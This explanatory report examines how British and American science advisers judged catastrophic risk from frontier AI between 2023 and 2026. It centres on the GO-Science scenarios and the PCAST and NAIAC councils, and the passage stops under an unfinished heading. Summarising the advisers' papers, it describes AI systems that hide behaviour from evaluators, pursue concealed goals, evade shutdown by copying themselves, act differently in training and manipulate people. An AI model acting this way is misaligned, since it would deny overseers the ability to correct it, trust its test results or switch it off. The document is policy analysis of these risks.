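# How government science advisers assessed catastrophic risk from frontier AI, 2023 to 2025

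## How scientific advice reaches governments, and what counts as catastrophic AI risk

Scientific advice to government is the expert judgement that ministers, presidents and officials use when a decision depends on technical facts. It comes from chief scientists and their offices, councils of outside experts, committees set up by legislatures, and the civil servants who rank the emergencies a country should prepare for. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several governments asked these advisers an unfamiliar question: could the most capable AI systems cause harm on the scale of a pandemic or a war, and how likely is that? The answers depended a good deal on which body a government asked, because the bodies differ in who sets their questions, who writes their advice, and whether anyone has to respond to it.

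### The channels of advice

The British government's senior scientist is the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, currently Professor Dame Angela McLean. According to the Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser*, the adviser reports to the cabinet secretary and the prime minister, but no statute defines the role. John Beddington, who held the post from 2008 to 2013, described it as "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion". The adviser heads the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), whose civil servants write its papers, usually after consulting academics and companies. Under the UK Government's *Chief Scientific Advisers and their officials* (2020), the office gives both "pro-active and demand-led" advice, so it can start its own work or answer a minister's question.

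Ministers need not reply to what GO-Science writes. Under the UK Government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), ministers should publicly explain any decision that departs from scientific advice, and should normally meet the chair of an advisory committee before rejecting its view. But these principles protect independent advisers and expressly exclude employed advisers and other civil servants, so they do not cover a GO-Science paper. A broader set of guidelines, restated in the July 2026 version of the UK Government's *Good practice guidelines for science advisory committees*, contains a similar request to departments about scientific advice in general, but neither the principles nor the guidelines are law.

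American law gives some advisers a stronger right to a response. The president's science adviser usually also directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), whose staff work for the president and can expect no public response. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) consists mostly of outsiders from universities and companies, whom the president appoints. When a presidential advisory committee such as PCAST issues a public report, Title 5 of the U.S. Code gives the president a year to send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction.

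The president can also let the council lapse. The January 2025 order that established the present council ends it after two years unless the president extends it, according to the White House text. The order allows up to 24 members, according to the Benton Institute's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*.

A council's advice depends on the questions it considers as well as on its standing. In May 2023, PCAST launched a working group on generative AI, led by the physicist Laura Greene and the mathematician Terence Tao. The group asked the public five specific questions, all about false or machine-made content and its effects on public life. It also asked generally how best to mitigate risks, so people could have raised concerns about AI-designed pathogens, but none of the five questions prompted them to.

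Congress provided for the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) in a law passed well before ChatGPT existed. Under that law, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce sets up the committee and appoints its members, who advise the president and the office that coordinates federal AI research. One of the thirteen topics the law assigns them is the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.

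NAIAC must report to the president and numerous congressional committees at least every three years, but the section that creates it does not require anyone to reply. The one-year rule in Title 5 arguably fills that gap, depending on whether NAIAC counts as a presidential committee. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* distinguishes committees created by a president from those required by statute, which would put NAIAC in the second group. Yet the Act defines a presidential committee as one that advises the president, which NAIAC does. NAIAC is also exempt from the rule under which most advisory committees expire after two years, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology's undated page, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, lists no forthcoming meetings.

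A government writes its national risk register itself, for its own use, and emergency planners work from the entries. In Britain, the Cabinet Office runs the process, departments draft the entries for the risks they are responsible for, and the chief scientific advisers contribute. The full assessment is classified, and the National Risk Register is its public version.

Testing institutes are newer. Britain and the United States had only just announced their AI Safety Institutes when governments and companies met at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the chairs' notes in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), one roundtable wanted the institutes to provide standardised benchmarks, while another thought their role still had to be worked out. The British institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and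 Technology. Its staff run the tests and write up the results, and no statute requires ministers to respond.

The last channel is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific literature commissioned by the governments at the Bletchley summit and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Independent researchers write the report, and a panel of experts nominated by some thirty countries comments on the drafts. Governments are not required to respond to the report.

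Official publication did not make these documents government policy. GO-Science labelled its paper, the UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), "Not a statement of government policy". The UK Government's (2023) discussion paper for Bletchley and the chairs' notes from the summit have similar disclaimers. Ministers could circulate alarming material without committing themselves to it, so these documents are not a reliable record of what the government believed.

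### What the terms mean

Frontier AI is the British government's term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK Government paper defines it relative to "today's most advanced models", so the models it covers change as the technology advances. In October 2023 it meant GPT-4 and a few rivals. An assessment from that month therefore covers systems that developers had far surpassed by the end of 2025.

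Officials usually divide the severe dangers into misuse and loss of control. Misuse means a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. The UK Government's press release for the British papers, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, narrowed this to "non-state actors" who might mount cyber-attacks or design bioweapons, which leaves out hostile states. Loss of control means an AI system acts against human intent and people cannot correct it or switch it off. The press release included only the first part of this definition, describing systems that act autonomously in ways that do not align with human intentions or values. That wording would cover a customer-service program that issues refunds against company policy, though such a failure could become catastrophic only if nobody could stop it.

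In its loosest common sense, catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties. Authors often use the phrase interchangeably with existential risk. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), tries to separate the two by how well states can cope, though its definitions bind no government. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response and at first overwhelms even that, with large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event overwhelms every state and ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

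Official usage is less consistent. GO-Science took existential risk to mean "a risk of human extinction or societal collapse", but acknowledged in the same note that definitions vary. It also referred to "catastrophic or existential risks" without defining "catastrophic". A week later, at Bletchley, the roundtable on loss of control used "existential" in much the same sense as GO-Science. On the same day, the roundtable on AI in society concluded that known frontier AI poses risks that are "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

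If someone used AI to help start an epidemic that killed two million people before governments contained it, CNAS would class this as a catastrophe. It would not meet GO-Science's definition of existential risk, because neither humanity nor society would have ended. A flood of forged videos that destroyed confidence in elections might meet the second roundtable's standard without killing anyone. The UK Government notes include both meanings of "existential" in one document, so counting how often officials wrote the word would be poor evidence of how seriously they took extinction.

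### Why the question is hard for advisers

Advisers can start to estimate the risk of a familiar hazard by counting past events. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Four in a little over a century gives a crude chance of about one in six for any five-year period, and epidemiologists can then debate whether farming, travel or vaccines have changed it. No AI system has caused a catastrophe through loss of control, but the relevant technology is only a few years old, which is too short a record to show whether the risk is negligible or substantial.

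Advisers therefore have to reason about mechanisms, but the UK Government paper explains that this is difficult too. A new capability causes damage only if the arrangements for managing it also fail, so an estimate needs a probability for each, and there are no past records on which to base either. GO-Science thought quantitative forecasts were of limited use because they rely on assumptions about the future and can miss factors such as regulation, public acceptance or the effects of combining several AI systems.

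Consulting experts does not resolve the uncertainty, because they disagree about whether and when human-level AI will arrive and how serious the risks are. Surveys between 2011 and 2022 gave dates from 2040 to 2068 for an even chance of human-level AI. The experts whom GO-Science consulted gave answers ranging from 2025 to 2070 to never, which cannot be sensibly averaged, and the office did not claim that they were a representative sample. The UK Government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* also notes that some experts believe some of the risks are overstated.

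AI developers know what their next models can do before anyone else does, and they disclose little about training data. In 2023 the most extensive evaluations tended to come from the companies, with limited peer review. GO-Science observed that many of those predicting the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence had a commercial interest in doing so, since a reputation for powerful models attracts investment. Advisers who rely on company experts take on that bias, but those experts also know the systems best. Governments tested models partly to avoid having to choose between biased expertise and none, though testing still requires the companies' cooperation.

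### Admitted, hedged or excluded

Given these difficulties, how advisers handled a particular scenario is a better guide to what they did than whether they called AI dangerous. They admit a scenario if they describe and assess it. They hedge if they name it as possible but don't assess it, or qualify it so heavily that a reader could not act on it. They exclude it if it lies outside their terms of reference or they never mention it.

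In pandemic influenza planning, for example, officials admit the scenario of a severe outbreak when they set out how many people it would infect, how many would die and how likely it is within five years. A committee hedges when it writes only that a far deadlier strain cannot be ruled out. A review of winter vaccine supply excludes the severe pandemic, quite possibly because nobody asked about it.

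Advisers who trace the steps to a disaster and judge it very unlikely have still included it in their assessment, not hedged, because others can examine and dispute their reasoning. A hazard can also be left out because of a listing rule rather than a judgement about its danger. The Institute for Government, in a text that partly predates 2023, describes the National Risk Register as a list of reasonable worst-case scenarios with at least a one in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. An asteroid a kilometre across strikes the Earth roughly once in half a million years, or one in 100,000 over five years, so under that rule it stays off the list however many people it would kill. If nobody can estimate a hazard's probability, officials cannot show whether it meets the threshold.

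The test applies to scenarios one at a time. The same authors may admit AI-assisted bioweapons, hedge on loss of control and exclude extinction.

### From the warnings of 2023 to the end of 2025

- March 2023: an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- May 2023: PCAST opened its inquiry into generative AI. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of leading AI companies, and the government's account of the meeting, which a forum post reproduced as *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, with many leading researchers among its signatories, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics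 and nuclear war.
- 25–26 October 2023: the British government released its discussion paper, the GO-Science paper and a third paper that drew on intelligence assessments. Sunak repeated the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, as reported in The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics*.
- 1–2 November 2023: the Bletchley summit took place. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration that, as CNAS notes, affirmed AI's potential for "catastrophic" harm.
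- May 2024: a second summit met in Seoul, just after Bengio's group had published its interim report.
- January 2025: President Trump signed the new PCAST order on the 23rd, the date in the Federal Register. On the 28th NAIAC approved a draft report with ten priorities for his administration, which MeriTalk's *Fed AI Committee Offers Recommendations for Trump* describes as a plan to advance American leadership in AI. The first full International AI Safety Report appeared the next day.
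- February 2025: a third summit met in Paris, and the British institute exchanged "Safety" for "Security" in its name.
- April 2025: the UK Government added GO-Science's longer report on AI scenarios for 2030 to the Bletchley papers.
- October and November 2025: Bengio's group issued two short updates to its report, having judged that the field was moving too fast for an annual edition.

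## Expert foresight: the UK Government Office for Science paper of October 2023

GO-Science wrote *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) in the six months before the Bletchley summit. Ten of its 132 numbered paragraphs (86 to 95) deal with existential risk. They rest on what experts told officials, since there were no past disasters to count and no systems of the relevant kind to test. The choice of experts and the officials' use of their answers therefore matter more than they would in a paper on flooding.

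### Fifty names

Officials worked on the paper from April to September 2023. They read published research, including many preprints not yet peer reviewed, and consulted more than 50 experts. GO-Science thanked the experts for contributing "often with unreasonable deadlines".

The acknowledgements name 50 people, several of whom hold two posts. The table counts each person once, by the affiliation printed beside their name. A post at an AI company, or at a group working on AI safety or governance, takes priority over a university post.

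| Affiliation | People |
|---|---|
| Universities | 21 |
| Companies that develop AI models | 14 |
| Public bodies and the OECD | 6 |
| AI safety, existential risk and AI governance groups | 5 |
| Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI | 4 |

Half of the company staff worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Microsoft had two people on the list, and Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, OpenAI and Stability AI had one each. Nobody came from Meta, although GO-Science named it, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as one of the firms able to build frontier models. The safety and governance row has two researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and one each from Apollo Research, Conjecture and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The totals would change under a different classification rule, because 28 of the 50 people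 had a university post of some kind, including three of the company staff.

The count shows who had access to the officials, but not who persuaded them or whether the choice of experts shaped the result. The list combines people who gave advice, attended workshops or commented on drafts, and it also includes officials from 18 departments and agencies, among them GCHQ. GO-Science warned that the paper did not necessarily reflect any individual's views. Many of the academics worked in fields not closely tied to the debate about extinction, such as ophthalmology, law and swarm robotics.

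### Building five futures

GO-Science wrote scenarios, which are stories about different ways the future could go, so that departments could test a policy against each. It did not try to predict what AI would be like in 2030. More than 30 experts from industry and academia took part in this work. The office counted over 70 across the paper and the longer report that followed, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). GO-Science promised that report "shortly" in October 2023 and dated it January 2024, but did not publish it until April 2025.

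The method combined workshops with general morphological analysis, a technique for listing every combination of a few variables and striking out those that make no sense. Officials began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five:

- capability: what the best systems can do, and how fast they improve;
- ownership, access and constraints: who controls the systems, and whether computing power or data run short;
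- safety: whether developers can make systems behave as intended, and check that they do;
- level and distribution of use: how far people and businesses rely on AI, and for what;
- geopolitical context: whether states cooperate or compete.

Each of the five variables had two extreme outcomes for 2030. For capability, the low extreme was a system that responds when called on and works under human oversight, and the high extreme was an "initial AGI" that sets its own goals and improves itself. These outcomes combine into 32 possible worlds. Officials tested every outcome against every other and dropped the worlds they found implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to select five they judged "sufficiently diverse and interesting".

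Nobody voted on how likely the scenarios were, so the fact that two of the five involve extremely capable AI does not mean officials gave such AI a 40% chance.

The Government Office for Science scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on the five uncertainties. A high score for access means almost anyone can obtain powerful models.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
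|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers release autonomous agents, and accidents and attacks follow | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Large firms automate much of some sectors, and unemployment brings a backlash | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many middling systems circulate, and criminals and hostile states exploit them | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
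| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A company launches what may be an AGI, and evaluators cannot tell whether it is safe | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI disappoints | Progress slows, and investors turn to other technologies | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Safety scores 4 or 5 in the worlds where a few firms control the models and 1 or 2 where access is open, a pattern the report does not mention. The set therefore has no world in which a large company deploys an extremely capable system with poor safety work. The workshop experts did not consider such a world far-fetched. They judged that high capability went naturally with controlled access, because only large firms can afford the computing power, and also with weaker safety, because safety measures tend to lag behind. The methodology chapter does not list the 13 shortlisted worlds, so it is unclear whether this one was eliminated by the coherence test or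 the vote. The omission is awkward because one of the three routes to catastrophe in the GO-Science paper begins with a single company pulling ahead of its rivals and its poorly controlled model failing.

GO-Science also deliberately left new British government interventions out of the scenarios, because a policy already written into a scenario could not be tested against it. Officials conceded in the longer report that it was implausible to imagine the government doing nothing until 2030. They "explicitly avoided" largely benign futures too, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require policy. These choices are sensible in a tool for testing policy, but they mean that the five troubled scenarios are not evidence of how probable trouble is.

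GO-Science also commissioned research on public attitudes, in which a research company showed members of the public the five scenarios and asked for their reactions. Participants agreed that safety mattered more than capability, and they found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. Officials had left pleasant futures out of the scenarios, which probably influenced these responses. The office acknowledged that the exercise was smaller and quicker than it would have liked.

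### Where the stories stop

The scenario "Advanced AI on a knife edge" comes closest to addressing existential risk. In the October 2023 version, a large company claims around 2030 that it has built an AGI. The system plans over many steps, sets its own sub-goals and works with little or no supervision, and cautious tests suggest that it may be able to improve itself. It has passed the agreed checks, but evaluators are unsure whether the results reflect its real behaviour or whether it has recognised the test and is hiding something. Some researchers fear that it could advance uncontrollably to superintelligence, with catastrophic consequences, but the public likes its new personal assistants, and some employers have shortened the working week.

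The story ends without anyone finding out whether the system is deceiving its evaluators. GO-Science closes by asking policymakers how to prevent existential risks if society comes to depend on such a system.

In both versions, the scenario that features bioweapons stops at a similar point, before any attack takes place. In the October paper, intelligence services in 2030 "start to become aware" of terrorist groups trying to develop such weapons with open-source AI. In the fuller version, the groups are developing them, and it seems only a matter of time before they succeed.

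The longer report puts more radical events in a separate category, "wildcards", which officials define as possible but not likely by 2030. One wildcard is a superintelligence that emerges after a system repeatedly improves itself. Another is a cyber-attack that makes a leading firm's models available to anyone. The Government Office for Science suggested using wildcards as sudden shocks to test plans. It thought superintelligence worth including because its effects could be so large, even though experts dispute that it could happen. The definition of a wildcard is about as close as the office came to giving its own estimate of likelihood, and it includes a date, which nothing in the ten paragraphs does.

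### Paragraphs 86 to 95

GO-Science describes the debate about existential risk as "loud and contentious". Its position is that, given the uncertainty, there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier systems could pose an existential threat if they are misaligned or inadequately controlled. GO-Science calls a system misaligned if it can pursue an objective in unintended ways, outside the limits its developers set and outside ordinary moral norms.

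The wording describes the evidence without estimating the size of the danger. To rule something out, an adviser needs either a long record in which it has not happened or a good theory of why it cannot, and neither existed for systems that nobody had built. GO-Science could have written the same sentence whether the true chance was one in five or one in a million, and it will stay true as long as the systems remain hypothetical. The sentence is still useful, because a minister who has read it can't claim that the experts dismissed the idea.

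Paragraph 88 sets out what would have to happen. A model must be given, or gain, some control over systems with large effects, such as weapons or finance, and then be able to manipulate them while making the safeguards ineffective. The harm could be indirect, such as a war resulting from an AI system's actions. It could come from a misaligned model seeking power or from side effects.

GO-Science drew three routes from the existing literature, citing sources including a survey of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues and a post on the web forum LessWrong.

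In the misalignment scenario, a self-improving system that can act in the physical world without supervision pursues its goal in a way that harms people. The system would have to be able to avoid correction or shutdown.

In the *single point of failure* scenario, competition leaves one company so far ahead that its model runs, or underlies, many key systems. Poor safety or misuse then makes those systems fail in unexpected ways.

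In the overreliance scenario, people give AI more and more control over critical systems they do not fully understand, until they can no longer take back control or contain a failure.

Overreliance on AI could lead to catastrophe even if no system resisted human control. If power companies, banks and hospitals all let AI systems run their operations, and over ten years lost the staff who used to do the work by hand, a bad update could do enormous damage. People would know how to switch the systems off, but doing so would stop the power, the payments and the hospitals.

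Experts also told officials which capabilities would make an existential threat more likely:

- agency and autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out many steps towards a goal without direct supervision;
- the ability to evade shutdown or oversight, including by copying itself or moving its own code to another machine;
- the ability to cooperate with other highly capable AI systems;
- situational awareness, for instance if a model behaves well in training because it can tell training from real use;
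- self-improvement.

Most of the five capabilities bear on misalignment, so a government that watched only for them would mainly be guarding against one of the three routes to catastrophe. On the other two routes, a company's model could become a single point of failure without any situational awareness, and people can come to depend on a system that never improves itself.

Experts disagreed about whether such capabilities could arise only by design or could also emerge unplanned as models grew. GO-Science pointed out that this matters for law because a legislature can forbid a company to build a self-copying program, but a ban works much less well on a property that no engineer intended and that may be discovered only after training.

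The proposed safeguards were just as uncertain. The technical safeguards GO-Science listed were more transparent models, ways to check that a model's aims match human intent, care over which tools a model can use, and "tripwires" that detect unintended behaviour and shut the system down. GO-Science described the necessary approaches as "currently not well developed", and experts held opposing views on whether they would work. Experts disagreed most sharply about the off switch, which would be much harder to design if future models developed a goal of avoiding shutdown, because the models would then have a reason to defeat it. Keeping AI away from robots might not help either, because some experts thought it likely that future models would be good at manipulating people into carrying out physical tasks.

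The paper mentions non-technical measures including compulsory reporting of large training runs and compulsory safety assessments. Officials noted that oversight would achieve much less if countries cooperated little and only a few applied it.

GO-Science described how loss of control could become catastrophic but gave no view of its own on how likely any of the routes was, reporting only what "many experts" thought. It therefore hedged the risk rather than admitting or excluding it, though its account was much more informative than a bare statement that disaster is possible.

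### What a minister could infer from "highly unlikely"

A busy minister would have read the executive summary, which differs from the ten paragraphs in small but important ways. One difference is in how they describe the likelihood: according to the summary, "many experts see this as highly unlikely", whereas in paragraph 87 many experts consider it a risk "with very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised".

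The last figure in the UK government paper is the probability yardstick, which British intelligence assessors use to match phrases to percentages. It runs from "remote chance" (0–5%) through "highly unlikely" (10–20%) and "unlikely" (25–35%) up to "almost certain" (95–100%). A minister who looked up "highly unlikely" would conclude that many experts put the chance of human extinction or societal collapse at 10–20%.

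Read by the yardstick, a sentence in the summary that was meant to reassure would mean that the sceptics held roughly the view that alarming headlines attributed to everyone else. A 10% chance is 2,000 times the National Risk Register's threshold of one in 20,000, and the same figure had been circulating in 2023 as a warning. GO-Science itself cites an essay in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asked whether half of AI researchers really gave AI a 10% chance of killing everyone. It does so to support its point that surveys of experts can suffer from small samples, poor design and selection bias.

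The yardstick's nearest term to "very low likelihood" is "remote chance", which covers anything from 5% down to zero. That range includes both 1%, which is 200 times the register's threshold, and one in a million, which is far below it.

There is some support for the yardstick reading. In its own forecasts, GO-Science called it "almost certain" that frontier models would become more capable and "highly likely" that a few companies would go on building them, apparently using the yardstick's terms. A reader who sees those phrases and then finds the table at the back has reason to apply it throughout. But the paper nowhere states that the yardstick applies to the views of outside experts, who had presumably not been asked to use it. When GO-Science restated the point in the longer scenarios report, it again wrote "very low likelihood". Most probably somebody shortened that phrase for the summary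 without thinking of the percentages.

Even with the right percentage, the sentence would have been vague. "Many" could mean 10 of the 50 or 40. The sentence also gives no period, and a 10% chance by 2030 is very different from a 10% chance by 2200. The office collected its experts' dates for the arrival of AGI and published the range, but it published nothing similar for existential risk. A table of anonymous estimates for a stated period would have been easy to add and would have shown how far apart the experts were.

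The summary also describes the threat differently. It covers systems that are "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled", whereas paragraph 86 omits misuse. It then sets three conditions: the systems would have to outpace safeguards, gain control of critical systems and be able to avoid being switched off. Those conditions describe a misaligned AI. They fit neither misuse, since a terrorist with a recipe for a pathogen does not need an AI that resists shutdown, nor overreliance, where people hand over control voluntarily. In the body of the paper a model may be "given or gain" control, but the summary keeps only "gain". Someone who read only the summary would think that existential risk required an AI to seize control, and might reasonably find that less plausible than the paper's full account.

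### The department's companion paper

The GO-Science paper was an annex to *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper from the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Eight outside experts reviewed the discussion paper. They included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had both warned about loss of control, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising inflated claims about AI. The others were Sara Hooker, William Isaac, Irene Solaiman, Alexander Babuta and John McDermid, who is also in the GO-Science paper's acknowledgements. The panel only commented, and the department stated that the discussion paper did not represent the panel members' views.

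The department was open about its slant. It subtitled the document "a discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk", and explained in the introduction that the paper focuses on evidence for risks and concludes that more research is necessary. GO-Science had left out benign futures in order to test policy, and the department concentrated on dangers because it wanted to argue for research. Both choices were legitimate, but neither paper was a balanced estimate of whether AI would turn out well. Together they gave summit delegates plenty of reasons for concern but no way to weigh them.

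The UK government discussion paper has a separate section on loss of control, with the headings "Humans might increasingly hand over control to misaligned AI systems" and "Future AI systems might actively reduce human control". These match GO-Science's "given or gain" and include the half that GO-Science's summary dropped. Both headings use "might", which is not a term on the yardstick and commits the department to very little.

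The department stressed another danger more than either of these. In the paper's introduction, it described the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI, and of AI's trustworthiness, that would permanently deny people the benefits. This is a strange risk to rank above a permanent loss of control, which would presumably deny people the benefits too. The sentence makes more sense as an explanation of why a government keen on AI was publishing a list of its dangers. The department added that it discussed the other risks to "galvanize action", so that the country could enjoy the technology.

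### The reaction, and the answer on near-term harms

The prime minister and the press were less cautious than either paper. Sunak compared the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and The Independent put the comparison in its headline, but GO-Science had written nothing similar.

Experts had been arguing about the subject since the spring, and GO-Science recorded both sides. Those who wanted governments to act could point to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and to the public warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who is also among the 50 names. Their case does not depend on a high probability, because an irreversible outcome deserves attention even at odds that planners would ignore for a flood. GO-Science said that understanding such an outcome early could let governments take good decisions without overly restricting the benefits of AI.

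The objections in paragraph 87 are of three kinds. Some experts thought the risk very improbable. Others complained that nobody can independently test claims about hypothetical systems, a criticism of the evidence that would hold even if the risk were real. A third group feared that the subject would draw attention away from immediate and certain harms. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna had made that last argument in *Scientific American* in 2023, under a title calling for a focus on real harm "over the End-of-Humanity Hype".

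GO-Science argued in paragraph 82 that work on current risks and work on future risks overlap. It said future risks will include more acute versions of today's, so work on today's is likely to be good preparation for some of them. It also conceded to critics that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient".

This works well for harms that differ mainly in scale. A bank that learns to detect cloned voices in 2023 will be better prepared for the fraud of 2030. It works less well for loss of control, where the feared behaviour has no everyday version to practise on. An engineer who removes bias from a recruitment tool learns little about how to shut down a system that resists. GO-Science accurately wrote "some future risks" but did not identify the others, which are the subject of the ten paragraphs. Officials also gave more space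 to future risks than to today's harms, which they declined to discuss in detail because other publications covered them.

### What events had overtaken by 2026

GO-Science revised its scenarios in June 2026 with the AI Security Institute and the department, so readers can check the 2023 expectations against the office's later account. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that AI systems already work with high autonomy and surpass experts in certain domains.

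The paper's description of AI agents became outdated fastest. In 2023 the best-known example was AutoGPT, a program that broke a goal into smaller tasks and used tools on the internet to complete them. Users found that it often got stuck in a loop, and GO-Science expected that anything beyond basic tasks would require significant developments. The 2026 report cites METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take a person. The length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time rose about 180-fold, from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. GO-Science cautions that these figures cover only one kind of work, which the models do not complete reliably.

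One of the five 2023 scenarios, "AI disappoints", is now out of date. It describes a 2030 in which systems still struggle with multi-step tasks and only a minority of users have even semi-autonomous agents. By 2026, frontier systems had already passed the lowest level of the 2023 capability scale, a system that mostly waits for a prompt. Even the lowest score on the new scale describes AI in 2030 that is substantially more capable than the AI of 2026. Investors may still be disappointed, and the mildest new scenario includes a market correction in 2028.

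In 2023 most of the experts expected open-source models to stay behind the leading laboratories, and the firms that GO-Science named as current or likely frontier developers were all American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that GO-Science says was trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs, and China has since led in models whose weights anyone can download. The broader expectation of a concentrated industry has proved more accurate. GO-Science still expects a few large companies to dominate the frontier until 2030, though in one of its five scenarios open models nearly catch up.

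The 2023 paper listed four things that could hold back progress: a shortage of computing power, an end to the gains from scale, a shortage of good data, and slow adoption. It quoted an estimate that demand for high-quality text would exceed supply by 2026. None of the four had stopped progress by the time of the revision. Capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. The new scenarios still include a possible slowdown caused by shortages of computing power or data, but place it after 2028.

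Some of the limitations GO-Science identified in 2023 have lasted. It noted then that deployed models did not learn from their users, and in 2026 it still thought AI might lack continuous learning in 2030. In 2023 it also found no agreed way to measure dangerous capabilities, and it now expects evaluation to become harder as systems improve.

The office's language about catastrophe became stronger. A key finding of the 2026 report is that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". In the 2023 summary, the closest statement was immediately followed by a note that many experts disagreed. The revised report adds a more favourable scenario, to better balance risks and opportunities, and a darker one called "Take-Off", in which American developers control systems that outperform experts at virtually every cognitive task, China is close behind,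 and the race has pushed safety aside. None of the 2023 scenarios featured AI that was at once extremely capable, controlled by a few developers and unsafe.

"Take-Off" also specifies that the AI systems have concealed goals, which "knife edge" left open. They picked up these goals by accident in training, and they already have significant control over critical systems. The scenario's summary ends when they "could cause severe harm" but have not yet caused any. The Government Office for Science places the likelihood of each scenario outside the report's scope, so a minister in 2026 had a more explicit account of the danger than in 2023 but still no official estimate of its probability.

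## Standing advisory councils in the United States and the European Union

GO-Science wrote for a summit on AI safety, so its subject included severe risk from the start. The standing advisory councils in Washington and Brussels were not preparing for such an event. They work on topics set by a president, a commissioner or their own members, and they learn much of what they know from invited speakers. In 2023 and 2024, two American councils and one European group published advice on AI. Their treatment of catastrophic risk depended heavily on the question each was answering and, in one case, on who had given evidence.

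### A working group on disinformation

In May 2023, PCAST asked its generative AI working group to "assess key opportunities and risks" and to advise on how to develop and deploy the technology as equitably, responsibly and safely as possible. This task was broad enough to include pandemics and systems that escape control, but most of the dangers PCAST named concerned information: disinformation campaigns, impersonation, polarisation, and a public that could no longer make sense of events. It also mentioned bias, privacy and intellectual property. The five questions it put to the public were about the information dangers.

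The group began with two panels at PCAST's public meeting on 19 May, one on how AI helps science and the other on its effects on society. It invited written submissions of up to five pages by 1 August and asked for "actionable ideas".

The people the group consulted fit the original subject well. The group listed 21 of them in the slides for *Supercharging Research* (2024), the PCAST report it eventually wrote. Five were members of NAIAC and five worked at OSTP. Several of the others specialised in faked media or in tracing where pictures and recordings came from, including Hany Farid of Berkeley, Andy Parsons of Adobe and Andrew Jenks of Microsoft. Another, Ben Buchanan, worked at the National Security Council. Nobody on the list came from an organisation devoted to AI safety, whereas five of the 50 people GO-Science named did.

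The working group had nine members at its launch. Four held senior positions at technology companies: William Dally of Nvidia, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Lisa Su of AMD and Phil Venables of Google Cloud. The other five were academics. All nine were still members when the group reported a year later, and John Banovetz of the manufacturer 3M had joined them. The group's subject had changed almost completely by then, but it is hard to attribute what the final report left out to a change in membership.

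### The question in the executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave PCAST a new question: what part could AI play in research on "major societal and global challenges"? In the introduction to its report, PCAST listed the subjects it was leaving to other agencies: national security and critical infrastructure, labour markets, the authenticity of images and video, intellectual property, education and criminal justice. The slides described the wider effects of AI as "beyond the scope of this report".

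The order divided up the work and assigned PCAST the part about science. The list shows that this left out both catastrophic risk and the authenticity of images and video, which the group had spent months on, so nobody had singled out catastrophic risk for removal.

Other parts of the same Biden order dealt with catastrophic risk, so the PCAST report alone gives a misleading idea of what worried the White House. The order required companies to report on models that could make it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon, or that could evade human control through deception. It also told the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI might be misused to create chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

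PCAST may well have helped to choose the narrower question, rather than having the president impose it. *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that members briefed Biden on AI in September 2023. Arati Prabhakar, his science adviser and one of PCAST's three co-chairs, later recalled that the council had met the president that year to discuss how AI was transforming research. The question in the October order closely matched that discussion. The council's physicists, chemists, engineers and executives also had good reason to prefer a question they were unusually well qualified to answer.

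### What PCAST wrote about danger

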